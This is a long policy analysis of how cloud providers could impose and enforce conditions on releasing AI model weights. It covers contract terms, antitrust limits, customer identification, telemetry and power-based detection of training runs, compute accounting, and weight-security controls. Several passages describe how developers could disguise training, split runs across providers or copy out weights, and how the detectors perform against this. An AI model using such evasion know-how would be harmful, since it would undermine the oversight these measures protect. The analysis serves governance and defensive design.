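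An audit clause would directly contradict OpenAI's contract with CoreWeave, in which CoreWeave promises not to open OpenAI's files and not to share OpenAI's confidential information with third parties without consent. The parties could rewrite both promises, but it would be easier for the customer to deal with the tester directly and give the provider only the result.

A right to halt a training run would also need new wording, because CoreWeave may suspend OpenAI's service only on listed grounds, which don't include a suspicion that OpenAI is about to publish a model. Holding the weights until the tester reports would be harder still, because CoreWeave may not copy OpenAI's files for anyone else and must follow a policy of retaining nothing. AWS agrees to keep a departing customer's files for 30 days so the customer can retrieve them, unless AWS ended the agreement for cause.

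A provider could add a weight-release promise to its contract with a page of text, but to check or enforce that promise against a customer like OpenAI, it would have to renegotiate the terms OpenAI cared most about.

### Existing agreements about releasing weights

The clearest examples of release terms attached to computing time are requirements to publish. In 2024 the European Commission's Large AI Grand Challenge divided 8 million hours of chip time on the public supercomputers LUMI and Leonardo among four startups. It expected them to publish their models under an open license for noncommercial use or to publish their research findings. Tilde, a Latvian winner, released a 30-billion-parameter model in 2025.

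A public program can easily require publication because it gives computing time away and attracts applicants who want to publish, so the winners have little reason to break their promise. A provider that forbids publication has a harder task because it charges for its machines and bars customers from something they may badly want to do.

The two kinds of condition could also conflict. European public supercomputers run on American chips. If the United States attached a ban on open release to the license for the next shipment, a startup's grant could require it to publish a model that the chip license required it to withhold. The program's alternative of publishing research findings would let the startup meet both conditions, so it would be worth keeping in future grants.

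Microsoft and OpenAI provide a commercial example. Under the revised partnership they announced in October 2025, OpenAI could now release open-weight models that met certain capability criteria, which the companies did not publish. Microsoft had a commercial reason to care about these releases because it was a major shareholder in OpenAI, its cloud provider and a seller of its models, and any rival cloud company can host an open model. OpenAI had released gpt-oss-120b two months earlier, so either the previous agreement allowed some releases or Microsoft had consented to that one. The revised partnership is still good evidence that a cloud provider can negotiate over the release of weights when it has enough at stake, but it doesn't show that a provider would do so for safety.

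### SpaceX and the Colossus contracts

Elon Musk made the best-known attempt to make a customer's access to computing power depend on its conduct. In May 2026 his company SpaceX agreed to rent Anthropic all of Colossus 1, a data center in Memphis with more than 220,000 Nvidia chips. Musk then wrote on X that SpaceX reserved the right to "reclaim the compute" if Anthropic's AI harmed humanity. Fortune (2026) called this a kill-switch clause, but noted that it was missing from the press release and might not be in the contract. Euronews (2026) found no confirmation either. Simon Willison, a software developer who blogs about AI, observed that Musk would presumably decide what counted as harm.

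A condition that forbids whatever "harms humanity" would be too vague to be a good template for a release term. Nobody could say in advance whether publishing a model's weights would violate it, so a customer that wanted to comply would not know how.

The terms that the companies disclosed to the SEC are more conventional. *Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) compares the two companies' filings. Anthropic has agreed to spend up to $120.5 billion under terms that run into 2029. Either company can end either agreement on 90 days' notice after an initial period, which ends in January 2027 for one agreement and March 2027 for the other. Musk had said in May that SpaceX wanted the short term. The Next Web's *Musk walks back the Anthropic Colossus deal to a six-month lease* noted that the short term allows SpaceX to take the machines back if it needs them to train its own Grok models.

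A supplier that can end a contract on 90 days' notice without proving a breach hardly needs a conduct clause. SpaceX, for example, could end its contract with Anthropic because it disliked something Anthropic had published. But 90 days is too long to prevent a release. With enough chips, a training run of 10^26 operations takes about two months, so a customer could start one the day it received notice and finish before it lost access to the machines.

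SpaceX would also lose a lot of revenue by using the exit. One customer supplied 34.5 percent of its revenue in the third quarter of 2026, about $5 billion, and Cape Fear Advisors cites a Bloomberg report that the customer is Anthropic. *SpaceX earns billions renting AI compute to Anthropic and Google* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that by November more than half of SpaceX's income came from those two tenants. But in June SpaceX told the SEC that it could easily find other customers for Anthropic's machines because advanced computing power was so scarce. If so, SpaceX can afford to be strict for as long as the shortage lasts.

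So far SpaceX has not been strict about open models. In June it agreed to rent capacity to Reflection AI, an American startup that intends to publish its models' weights, for $150 million a month through 2029 (Constantin 2026, *SpaceX Reflection AI deal*). There is no public sign that SpaceX asked Reflection for any promise about those weights.

### What a provider would lose by asking

A promise not to publish weights would require no change from Anthropic but would end Reflection's business plan. If a cloud provider demanded that promise from every customer, it would keep those least likely to publish and lose the others. The provider's own record would look excellent, but the customers it lost would train their open models in another company's data center and release them anyway.

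Large developers can move work between providers because they already use several. 凤凰网's *Anthropic与SpaceX签署最高845亿美元算力协议，可提前90天发通知解除* (2026), a Chinese-language report citing Reuters, says that Anthropic planned to spend at least $518 billion on infrastructure over ten years, including with Amazon, Google and Microsoft. SpaceX's share at that time was at most $84.5 billion, or about a sixth. A developer of that size could use the provider with the least restrictive terms for the model it meant to publish, and keep renting from stricter providers for everything else.

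Some providers also own part of their customers. PitchBook (2026) describes Amazon and Google as both Anthropic's largest shareholders and its largest revenue counterparties. If such a provider suspended its customer, it would lose rental income and reduce the value of its stake. Ownership can also help, since a shareholder may learn of a planned release early and can object in private. But a shareholder's main interest is the company's value, which a cautious release policy may or may not serve.

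Chip makers have the opposite incentive. Nvidia signed the July 2026 statement in favor of open weights, and it has invested in both CoreWeave and Reflection. Constantin notes that Nvidia is on both sides of the Reflection deal, because it supplied the chips that SpaceX rents to Reflection, which Nvidia partly owns. A specialist provider like CoreWeave depends on Nvidia for new chips, so it would hesitate to adopt a term that reduced demand for them.

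Providers sometimes act against important customers. In September 2025 Microsoft disabled some services to a unit of Israel's defense ministry, after journalists reported that the unit was using Azure to store intercepted Palestinian phone calls. Microsoft said it had relied on its own business records and had not read the customer's data. This is encouraging for release conditions, because the publication of weights is even easier to see from outside. But Microsoft acted after a public scandal, and its terms already prohibited mass surveillance of civilians. A cloud company whose terms don't mention weights would have to come up with grounds for objecting after the release.

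### Why providers can't simply agree on a common term

If all the large providers adopted the same release condition, no developer could avoid it by switching providers. Adopting it together would be legally risky under American antitrust law. A company acting alone may generally choose its customers and terms, but the Sherman Act prohibits agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade.

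In *Fashion Originators' Guild v. FTC* (1941), the Supreme Court held that dress designers could not jointly refuse to sell to shops that stocked copies of their designs, even if the copying was itself wrong. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the Court rejected engineers' argument that their ban on competitive bidding protected the public from dangerously cheap work. Cloud companies would be making a similar argument if they jointly refused to serve developers of open models on safety grounds. Their motive would also look suspect, since Amazon, Google and Microsoft sell access to closed models that compete with the open ones.

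Heim and colleagues acknowledge that regulators in the United States and Britain were already examining the ties between cloud companies and AI developers. They expect their proposals to have only a limited effect on competition, because the measures would cover few providers and only customers with very large workloads. That expectation is reasonable for rules that a government imposes on everyone, but less so for a private agreement, because frontier model developers need those few providers.

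Providers have safer options. They can jointly ask Congress for a rule, because antitrust law generally protects lobbying. An independent body could also publish a model clause that each company was free to adopt, change or ignore, provided the companies did not secretly agree to insist on it. A model clause would save drafting costs, but a strict provider could still lose customers to less strict rivals.

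### When a provider would need a law

Without a law, a provider is most likely to restrict releases by small customers on standard terms, where it can post a new policy and lose little revenue if they leave. It might also ask closed developers for a promise that would not require them to change anything, especially if insurers or shareholders wanted one. During a chip shortage, a provider with a long waiting list could demand more. A provider seems unlikely to volunteer to inspect the files of a customer that pays it billions of dollars a year, or to cut off a successful open developer before anyone has been hurt.

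A law would solve the problem of rivals by binding all of them, and the antitrust problem by replacing their agreement with a public rule. It would also fit existing contracts better than a private condition does. Even OpenAI's contract allows CoreWeave to suspend service when a court order or a regulator's legally binding demand requires it, though an official's informal request would not be enough. AWS's looser standard agreement lets the company terminate at once to comply with "requests of governmental entities". Pressure of that kind could lead to a First Amendment claim against the officials.

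A law and a contract term would work best together. If CoreWeave suspended OpenAI's service because of a binding demand, OpenAI would normally stop paying for the idle machines, unless the suspension resulted solely from its own breach of the contract. If the order form included a release condition, a regulator could therefore order a suspension after a forbidden release, and OpenAI would still have to pay. Without that condition, CoreWeave would lose the income during the suspension and would have a strong reason to help OpenAI get the order lifted.

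## Finding the customers and training runs that are covered

A release condition in a developer's cloud order form might apply once a training run passes 10^26 operations. The provider can ask for a test or refuse the next order only if it knows about the run, so it has to work out who the customer is, whether the rented machines are training a model, and how many operations the training has used. A developer with its own data center has no cloud provider to do this.

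Most customers can immediately be ruled out because they rent too little computing power. Heim and colleagues estimate that a run of 10^26 operations takes about 60,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips for 90 days, with the chips achieving 34 percent of their top speed. A provider will have only a few customers of that size, so it can check them thoroughly and leave everyone else alone.

### Who the customer is

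Cloud companies already collect customers' names, billing addresses, payment details and login IP addresses, but customers can falsify much of this. That hardly matters for a student with a credit card, but for someone ordering tens of thousands of chips, the provider can use the "know your customer" (KYC) checks that banks use. Banks investigate their riskiest clients in more depth, and sometimes commission intelligence reports on the people who ultimately own a company.

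A provider that enforces a release condition also needs to know who owns each customer, because the sample clause binds the customer's affiliates as well as the customer, and some of them may be customers too. If three companies name the same controlling person, the provider should count their training together.

In 2024, the US Commerce Department proposed defining a customer's "beneficial owner" as an individual who exercises substantial control over the customer or holds at least 25 percent of it, according to the National Law Review. The ownership half of this test works well for a shell company with one hidden owner, but less well for a startup with a dozen investors. Perhaps nobody holds 25 percent of the startup, and the provider would then have to rely on the control half.

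Identity checks reveal nothing about a customer's models, so they expose less of a developer's confidential information than any of the later steps. The privacy problems concern the personal documents of the customer's owners, and arise mostly when those documents are sent across borders. Heim and colleagues point out that Europe's top court struck down two successive agreements on sending personal data to the United States. They suggest that providers could report a customer from an allied country to that country's government, which would then share some information with the US government.

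### The 2024 proposal

The definition comes from a rule that the Commerce Department proposed on January 29, 2024, but never put into force. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security, the rule would have required American cloud providers and their foreign resellers to run "Customer Identification Programs".

The proposal served two purposes that did not fit together well. It rested on two executive orders, according to the text reproduced by Justia (2024). The January 2021 order called for identity checks to stop foreign hackers from renting American servers, and President Biden's October 2023 order added reports on AI training. Providers would therefore have to identify every foreign customer, however small, although only a handful could train a large model. Heim and colleagues note complaints that this broad requirement would do little against hackers while harming privacy and driving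 business to foreign providers.

President Trump revoked Biden's order, which removed the basis for the reports, but he left his own 2021 order in place. The department could still have finished the identity checks under that order but did not. AGORA, a database of AI policy documents, still listed the rule as not enacted in March 2025 in its entry *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*. According to *Closing the Remote Access Loop*, published in Issues in Science and Technology in June 2026, cloud providers had "no binding obligation to verify their customers". The November 2026 rule has since changed that for large customers with a headquarters or ultimate parent in China or another listed country.

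Even a finished rule would not have covered American developers. A provider can ask them for ownership records as a condition of a large order, and most would probably agree, since their banks and investors already ask for them.

### Telling training from other work

A customer with 50,000 chips might be training a model, running a finished one for millions of users, or simulating the weather. Training looks different from the outside because the chips work in step. Each chip processes some data, then they all exchange results and update the weights, repeating the cycle about once a second for weeks. The machines send each other a lot of data in a regular pattern but little to the internet. When a developer serves a finished model, internet traffic flows in and out all day as people use it.

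| Evidence | What it shows | Could the customer distort it? | What it gives away |
|---|---|---|---|
| Billing records | Type and number of chips, hours rented | Hardly | Size and timing of the project |
| Network traffic | Which machines work together, how much data leaves | Yes, probably at a cost in speed | Volumes and patterns, but not content |
| Power use | The rhythm of the work | Yes, at a cost in speed | Little from a slow meter, more from a fast probe |
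| Readings from the chips | How busy processors and memory are | Yes, and a customer who controls the machine could fake them | How efficiently the developer trains |
| Code and data | Almost everything | With difficulty | Trade secrets |

Providers already collect the first three for billing and maintenance, and some collect the fourth.

Heim and colleagues proposed that the customer declare the purpose of a large job and that the provider check the declaration with an automated classifier, following up where the two disagree. The best results they could cite in 2024 came from classifiers that sorted AI jobs into ten model types with 95 percent accuracy. They warned that a 5 percent error rate might be too high when a false alarm could bring regulatory scrutiny on a customer.

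Classifiers have improved since then. In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) took nine readings a second from each chip, including temperature, power draw and memory use, across 1,404 runs on nine models of Nvidia chip. Their classifier told training from other work with 98.2 percent accuracy and wrongly flagged 3.06 percent of the jobs that weren't training. When they disguised the training, accuracy fell to between 43 and 87 percent on the hardest cases.

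The provider should use billing records to pick out very large jobs before running the classifier, because the number of false alarms grows with the number of jobs it checks. At a 3 percent false-alarm rate, running the classifier on 1,000 jobs that were not training would wrongly flag about 31 of them. If the provider first narrowed the list to 20 very large jobs, it would expect less than one false alarm.

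Another weakness of chip readings is that they pass through software that somebody has to trust. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) instead clamped a current probe around the power cables of a single Nvidia H200. From five seconds of recording, their classifier could distinguish training, inference and non-AI work with 97 percent accuracy, including for AI models it had never encountered. They also tested four ways of disguising training, each with a classifier that had learned only from the other three. The classifiers detected at least 99 percent of the training in three cases and 48 to 88 percent in the fourth, where an extra rule raised detection to at least 98 percent.

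In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) simulated metering the whole building instead. A meter that took at least two readings a second detected at least 96 percent of undisguised training in five-minute windows, with a false-alarm rate of 1 percent. A day has 288 such windows, so a data center with no training would still set off about three alarms a day if each window counted alone. They therefore also combined the windows over a day, which reduced false alarms to 0.1 percent per run. The best disguise they found hid training in up to 73 percent of individual windows, but they still detected at least 87 percent of those runs within a day.

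None of these tests comes close to the size of a covered run. Gargiulo and Kulp used one chip, Rahman and Tajdari used at most eight together, and Kimpson and colleagues had no measurements from a real data center. Scale probably makes detection easier, though, because large training runs cause power swings big enough that grid operators treat them as an engineering problem. False alarms are a bigger worry, since other work with a regular cycle also triggers the building meter. An alarm can justify asking the customer a question, but it shouldn't be enough to suspend anyone.

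Disguising a training run also takes more time and computation. The four disguises that Gargiulo and Kulp tried slowed training by 28 to 69 percent, which would stretch a two-month run to about three to six and a half months. In small-scale training, the best disguise against the building meter required 93 to 267 percent more computation to reach the same result. A developer that wants to publish a leading open model can't easily accept such delays when open models are only about four months behind closed ones.

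Faster measurement threatens confidentiality. Gargiulo and Kulp list earlier experiments in which researchers used physical signals from chips to reconstruct a model's design, and even its weights. A provider that installed fast probes to protect weights could create a new way to steal them. But the probe can be slower. Gargiulo and Kulp lost little accuracy when they kept only one reading in 256, and the building meter needs only two readings a second.

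All three studies sort jobs into training and other work, but those categories don't quite match what a release condition covers. During reinforcement learning, a model generates attempts that look like inference, yet the sample clause includes them. A provider that counted only the jobs its classifier labeled as training would therefore get too low a total.

### Counting operations

A provider can do what Heim and colleagues call compute accounting with the EU's formula of chips × hours × peak speed × utilization. It knows the chips and hours from its invoices and the peak speed from the manufacturer. It has to measure the utilization, assume it, or ask the customer.

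An H200 can perform about 10^15 operations a second in the usual 16-bit format, or 4 × 10^14 at 40 percent utilization. At that rate, a run of 10^26 operations takes about 69 million chip-hours, which is 58 days on 50,000 chips.

The number of chip-hours depends heavily on utilization. The same run takes 93 million at 30 percent utilization and 56 million at 50 percent. Heim and colleagues estimate 130 million chip-hours, which is 1.6 × 10^26 operations by the same arithmetic, since an H100 is about as fast as an H200. Two careful people can easily disagree about whether a run near the threshold has crossed it.

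However, the provider can be certain that a customer who has rented fewer than 28 million H200-hours hasn't performed 10^26 operations on them in 16-bit arithmetic, because no chip runs faster than its peak speed. The condition has to name the arithmetic format, because the chip performs twice as many operations a second in 8-bit arithmetic, which would cut the figure to 14 million hours.

Above that line the provider needs better information. Chips have counters that record how many instructions they execute, and the provider can also estimate the work from memory traffic or power use. Power use gives only a rough estimate because it doesn't rise in proportion to the computation. All of these methods give an upper limit, since some of the operations may have been unrelated to the model.

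The provider learns nothing new about the customer by counting chip-hours, since it already has the invoices. Utilization is more sensitive because it shows how efficiently a laboratory trains, and several cloud companies train competing models. The customer could have an independent engineer certify a single average figure, so that the provider would never have to handle the underlying readings.

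### Which stages count

To train a model, developers prepare data, sometimes with the help of another model, start over after mistakes, and abandon versions that turn out badly. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) recommends counting data preparation and any teacher model used for distillation, but not openly available resources. It also recommends counting repeated computation and abandoned versions, which earlier guidance left out, because developers could otherwise omit a substantial part of the total.

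These choices can decide whether a run is covered. Suppose a customer used 90 million chip-hours at 40 percent utilization, or 1.3 × 10^26 operations, including 25 million chip-hours on versions it abandoned. Without those 25 million, the total is 9.4 × 10^25 operations and the condition doesn't apply. The sample clause doesn't address this. It should count abandoned versions and repeated work toward the model they were meant to produce, and exclude unrelated experiments.

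The provider's invoice combines all of this, so only the customer can separate it. A list of a laboratory's failed experiments is close to a research plan, and most developers would refuse to show it to a cloud company that competes with them. The independent tester who will later examine the model could read the records and tell the provider only whether the total exceeded the threshold.

The provider knows even less when a customer brings weights from elsewhere. It can see that a large file arrived, but not how much computation went into making it. If the customer started from DeepSeek V4 Pro, the published estimate would add about a tenth of the threshold to the count. If the customer started from its own unpublished model, the provider would have to rely on a signed statement.

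### One run at four providers

Suppose the customer divides the 58-day run equally among four providers.

| | Chips | Chip-hours | Operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole run | 50,000 | 69 million | 10^26 |
| Each provider's share | 12,500 | 17 million | 2.5 × 10^25 |

Each provider would find that the customer had used far less than the threshold of 28 million chip-hours on that provider's machines. The run would still be covered, but no provider would know that it was. The sample clause counts all the chip-hours used to train the model, wherever the training took place. The customer may not be hiding anything, since large developers already use several clouds and one provider may not have 50,000 chips free.

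The simplest remedy is to require customers to state, before each large order, how much computation they have used or plan to use elsewhere for the same model. This would cover honest customers without any monitoring, and if a customer lied, the false statement would be easier to prove later than a hidden plan.

Checking the statement requires adding up the providers' records. *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible* (Seferis and Fist, 2026) describes a way to do this. The term "compute structuring" comes from banking, where criminals split a large deposit into small ones that the bank doesn't have to report. Seferis and Fist would have each provider record a job's total operations, its operations per second and the speed of the connections between its machines. A job that exceeds the thresholds for all three would count as training, and a job that exceeds only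 one or two would count as possible training. A central body would then add up each customer's flagged jobs, whether they ran one after another or at the same time while exchanging data.

They set the reporting line for total operations at about 10^24, a hundredth of the threshold, so that the parts of a divided run are still large enough to report. In the example, each provider would report its 2.5 × 10^25, and the central body would add these up to 10^26. Heim and Egan also advised the US government to monitor use below the threshold for this reason in *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure-as-a-Service*.

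A threshold on computing speed would flag the customer in the example even if providers didn't pool their reports. Seferis and Fist would set it so low that a customer who stayed under it would need three or four years to finish a training run. For a run of 10^26 operations, that threshold is roughly 800 to 1,100 H200s at full speed, and each provider in the example has rented out 12,500. Seferis and Fist argue that a customer can add extra activity to disguise training but can't reduce the computation it needs.

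Low cutoffs also cover many customers who will never train a frontier model. At peak speed, fewer than 400 H200s perform 10^24 operations in a month, and plenty of companies rent that many. Seferis and Fist accept extra inspections to avoid missing a dangerous run, and they expect few customers to be involved. At these cutoffs the number could be large, so the central body should add up the records first and contact only customers whose combined total comes near the threshold.

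They also assume that fewer than ten providers can host frontier training and that these providers report. Amazon, Google, Microsoft, CoreWeave and SpaceX account for five in the United States alone. If one of the four providers in the example did not report, the central body would find only 7.5 × 10^25. It would therefore need to ask any customer with a total that high about compute it used elsewhere.

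Seferis and Fist say their method would fail for a run whose parts hardly need to exchange data. When they wrote, researchers had tried such training only at a tiny fraction of frontier scale. The methods have been improving, and Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025), in *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, expect them to make divided runs more common and harder to detect. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) raises the possibility that developers could train frontier models this way without any large data center. The central body could reduce this problem by adding up everything a customer rents, whether or not the machines communicate, and letting the customer explain why the jobs are separate.

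Pooled reporting requires more trust from customers than any of the other measures, because the records would show when each laboratory was training and on what scale, which would be useful to its competitors. Seferis and Fist suggest replacing names with identifiers, but so few companies rent 50,000 chips that people in the industry could guess who they were. Providers should therefore send the records to a public body instead of to each other, which would also avoid an exchange of sensitive information between competitors. The body needs only an identifier, the dates and the chip-hours. Contracts like CoreWeave's with OpenAI forbid the provider to share confidential information, so the provider would need a law or the customer's consent to send the records.

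### Machines the provider cannot inspect

Many of the largest customers rent bare machines. The provider supplies the hardware, power and network, and the customer installs all the software, including the operating system. Rahman and Tajdari's method assumes that a cloud customer does not control the operating system, so on a bare machine the chips would need protected hardware to keep the customer from altering the readings.

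The provider still has its invoices and controls the power supply and network switches. Encryption hides the content of the traffic between machines, but not its volume or timing. The provider can therefore tell how much computation the customer could have performed and whether the machines were working together.

Power meters suit this situation best because they sit outside the machine, but their readings are harder to interpret in a building with several tenants. In the simulations by Kimpson and colleagues, the main job accounted for 90 percent of the computing load's peak power. A customer renting a quarter of a building would be much harder to pick out from a meter that measures the whole building, so the provider would need to measure that customer's racks separately.

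The customer could also prove what it did without revealing how it did it. Some recent chips, including the H100, have a sealed area that runs code and certifies the result while keeping everything else private. A customer might use it to prove the total number of operations in a training run. Heim and colleagues reported in 2024 that researchers had done little work on using such sealed areas for training, and that nobody had fully tested these techniques in commercial use.

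Until such proofs are practical, the provider can write into the contract that every chip-hour the customer rents counts toward the threshold at an agreed utilization, unless the customer shows the tester otherwise. The provider could then calculate the total from invoices, which the customer can hardly alter, without looking inside the machines. A customer that mostly served finished models would bear the burden of proving it, but could do so with traffic records that reveal much less than its code.

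## Keeping the weights where the condition says they must stay

Once training ends, the customer holds the model weights, which it has promised to guard and to give only to named recipients. A thief could copy the weights, or the customer could give them to someone else. A weight-release condition has to prevent both, although the customer owns the weights and employs most of the people who guard them.

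A supplier can set a security standard and send auditors, limit how much data leaves the data center, or lock the weights so that nobody can run them without a key.

### RAND's five security levels

The sample clause leaves the security standard to a Schedule A, which still has to be written. The usual starting point is a 2024 report by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues, mostly at the research institute RAND. They rank systems by the strongest attacker each could probably stop. In its summary, *Securing AI Model Weights*, the security company Irregular, whose chief executive co-wrote the report, counts 38 distinct ways to attack the weights.

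| Security level | Attackers the system could probably stop |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Professionals looking for an easy target |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and disloyal insiders |
| SL4 | Routine operations by the leading state hacking agencies |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable of those agencies |

SL3 is a sensible minimum for a release condition because it is the lowest level that covers insiders, and an angry or idealistic employee could post the weights as easily as a spy could steal them. Some developers may struggle to meet even that level. The speaker in *Security*, a talk on the website of the research group FAR.AI, said that some laboratories still keep weights on researchers' own machines, including laptops, but expected them to confine the weights to data centers.

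An ordinary contract can't realistically require SL5. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* proposes a national program to achieve it, and the first version of an *SL5 Standard for AI Security* appeared only in 2026. A customer that agreed to SL5 now would be promising to meet a standard that specialists are still defining.

The five levels rank attackers, so none of them deals with the owner of the weights, such as a developer that publishes its own model.

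### What the Diffusion Rule asked of data centers

RAND's levels describe results, but a contract needs duties that somebody can check. BIS wrote a list of such duties for the validated data centers in its AI Diffusion Rule, and AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025) preserves the text. Operators would have had to follow nine controls in addition to FedRAMP High, the US government's strictest security standard for cloud services that handle unclassified data. For example, the rule banned windows in server areas and required either guards on patrol around the clock or an intrusion alarm with a 15-minute response.

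Operators also had to keep covered weights on devices that held no other organization's data, log how people used the systems, and limit data flow through every interface that could reach the weights. They had to refuse unescorted access to anyone who had worked for the Chinese military or intelligence services, or for a company on a US blacklist. An accredited outside assessor would have attested once a year that operators met the main security standard. Operators had to keep records for five years, open them to BIS on request and report any requirement they failed to meet. An operator that broke the rules could lose its validated status and its access to chips.

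Nobody knows how well the security requirements would have worked, because the Bureau of Industry and Security gave operators until January 15, 2026, to meet them and abandoned enforcement eight months before that deadline. The January 2026 rule on H200-class chips does make exporters verify a buyer's physical security, as PolicyRisk's *Nvidia Chips Get Green Light for China with Strings Attached* notes.

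A drafter could take most of a Schedule A from the Diffusion Rule's list. But the list, like the rule's control on weights, exempted the "intentional publication of model weights, data, or code", so the drafter would have to remove that sentence.

### What an auditor would check

An auditor would start with the list of people and programs that can read the weights, and compare it with staff records to find people who have left or changed jobs. Programs need as much attention as people, since a backup service can copy a file every night without anyone thinking about it.

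The copy log should record who made each copy, who approved it and where it went. The auditor can test the log by picking entries and looking for the files, then by searching the storage for large files and looking for their entries. A cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint that changes if even one bit of the file changes, shows whether two files are identical. A copy rounded to lower precision has a different hash, so the auditor also needs an explanation for any other file big enough to hold such a copy.

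If the operator encrypts the weights, the auditor would check where the operator keeps the keys, how many people must approve the use of a key, and whether the operator replaces the keys when a key holder leaves. For staff screening, the auditor need only read the files of a sample of people with unescorted access and check that they were screened before their access began.

A yearly audit is too slow for the sample clause, whose ban on publication normally lasts 12 months, because the auditor might arrive after the ban had expired. A better schedule is a first audit as training ends, when the final weights first exist, followed by monthly reviews of the logs. Some visits should be unannounced. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, makes this point about a bill that allows "periodic" inspections of exported chips, because a company that knows the date can move incriminating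 hardware off the site. Hiding a file is even easier, so the system should write its log in real time to storage that the customer can't edit.

Even a perfect audit can't prove that no other copy exists, because copying a file leaves the original unchanged and logs cover only the systems that write to them. An auditor can show that the customer had good controls and followed them on the days and in the samples examined. That is useful evidence that the customer wasn't careless, but if the customer intends to publish the weights, the audit offers little protection beyond a chance of noticing the preparations.

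An audit of the weights also does not cover what the staff know. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) describes techniques that can leak through a short conversation or a glance at a screen, and identifies 44 ways to steal them. A rival that learned the techniques would still need the computing power to train its own model, so a condition that covers only the weights keeps most of its value.

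### Limits on copying out

A supplier that controls the network can do more than inspect. Moonshot's Kimi K3, which anyone can download, is a convenient example because its size is public. The files total 1.56 terabytes, as Willison (2026) noted on the day of the release. A 100-gigabit link, which is ordinary equipment in a large data center, would move them in about two minutes:

1.56 × 10^12 bytes × 8 bits ÷ 10^11 bits per second ≈ 125 seconds

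If the provider capped outbound data at 10 gigabytes a day, the same copy would take 156 days. Open models trail closed ones by about four months, so a thief who started on the day training ended would probably finish after open models had caught up. The provider would also have five months to detect the theft.

The drafter has to base the limit on the smallest useful copy of the model. According to Moonshot AI's model page, *Kimi K3*, K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, so the published files use only about 4.5 bits for each. At the 16 bits that developers often use, the model would fill 5.6 terabytes and take 560 days to transfer out. A provider that calculated its limit from the larger file would think it had more than three times as much protection as it did. Smaller models are harder to contain, and one with 120 billion parameters, stored as compactly as K3, would take only a week to transfer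 out.

#### What a limit does to ordinary work

A limit of 10 gigabytes a day averages less than one megabit a second, slower than almost any home connection. This is tolerable during training, because little of the traffic leaves the data center, and progress reports and error logs would fit within the limit. But one researcher using a remote desktop at two megabits a second would use 7 gigabytes in an eight-hour day, so the team would have to work in text instead.

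Backups are a bigger problem. A careful developer keeps a copy of its partly trained model in a second building in case of fire, and a developer that splits its training between providers has to move the weights between them. The provider can allow these transfers by opening a separate encrypted route to each named recipient, exempt from the daily limit, and requiring two people to approve every transfer. The limit then applies only to traffic that leaves this group of buildings, and the weights are only as secure as the least secure building in the group.

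A small limit on outbound data becomes unworkable once the customer starts to sell access to the finished model, and raising the limit to meet demand weakens the protection. A token of English text takes up about four bytes, so a limit of 10 gigabytes a day allows 2.5 billion tokens. If each user reads 2,000 tokens a day, that serves 1.25 million people, before counting the formatting that web traffic carries. Ten thousand one-megabyte pictures would also use up the limit. A service with 10 million such users would need at least 80 gigabytes a day, and at that rate K3's weights could be copied out in under three weeks.

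The Diffusion Rule addressed this well by making the operator work out how much data each interface legitimately needed and block anything above that rate. If the legitimate rate was still high enough to extract the weights in six months or less, the interface could offer only a few defined functions, such as answering questions. A chat service could then send users as much text as they wanted, but only through a program that had no command for sending a file. K3 would have needed this protection even with a limit of 10 gigabytes a day, because its weights could be extracted in 156 days. The operator could leave a general-purpose connection open only if the limit fell to about 8.5 gigabytes a day.

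A limit on outgoing data also restrains the owner, which an audit can't do. A developer that decided to publish K3 from a provider's data center would need 156 days or the provider's cooperation. The limit works even on bare-metal machines, because the provider still controls the network switches. But somebody could carry the 1.56 terabytes out of the building on a pocket-sized drive, so the provider also needs to search people and control ports. The limit hardly affects distillation, since a rival can collect billions of output tokens through the permitted interface.

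### Sealed processors

Encryption protects weights on a disk or in transit, but a chip has to decrypt them to run the model, and an administrator of the machine could normally read them at that point. Confidential computing aims to prevent this with the sealed area built into chips such as the H100. The machine starts in a protected mode and takes a fingerprint of the software it is about to run. The processor signs the fingerprint with a secret that the manufacturer built into the processor. Whoever holds the key to the weights checks the signature and compares the fingerprint with a list of approved software. If both checks pass, they send the key into the protected part of the machine, which is the only place the weights appear in readable form.

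Microsoft's Azure cloud, for example, already rents H100s that run in confidential-computing mode. Customers use this mode mainly to protect their data and models from the cloud company. It is less mature for training, where thousands of chips must exchange partly trained weights and every connection between them needs protection.

Confidential computing normally protects the customer from the provider, but a release condition requires protecting the weights from the customer. The technology can do this only if the approved software cannot write the weights out. Someone other than the developer must therefore approve the software, because a developer who chooses it can add one line that saves an unencrypted copy.

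The known weaknesses are mostly physical. Manufacturers designed the protection mainly against malicious software and dishonest remote administrators, and it is weaker against a person who can open the machine. In 2025 academic researchers published an attack called TEE.fail, which extracted signing secrets from server processors with cheap equipment attached to the memory. With such a secret, an attacker can make an unprotected machine look like a protected one and receive the key. A cloud provider can guard against its tenants doing this because it controls the building, but an exporter has no such defense once the chips are in the buyer's hands.

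### Chips that need a license to run

Researchers have proposed building the restriction into the chip so that it stays in place after the chip is sold. The think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS) argued for such hardware in its 2024 paper *Secure, Governable Chips*. The same year, RAND researchers described a version they called offline licensing. The chip would need a signed license to run, and each license would cover a certain amount of computing. When that ran out, the chip would stop until the owner obtained a new license. The owner could load the license by hand, so the chip would not need an internet connection.

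*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) develops a more general design for the British research funding agency ARIA. Each AI chip would come with a second processor, the guarantee processor, which would check that the work complied with a set of rules. A secure enclosure around both would resist tampering. The guarantees are "flexible" because the parties could update the rules. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) compares ways to build this, including new chips, additions to existing ones and a repurposed network card. It also describes how chips could form an encrypted cluster, which a lock on training would need.

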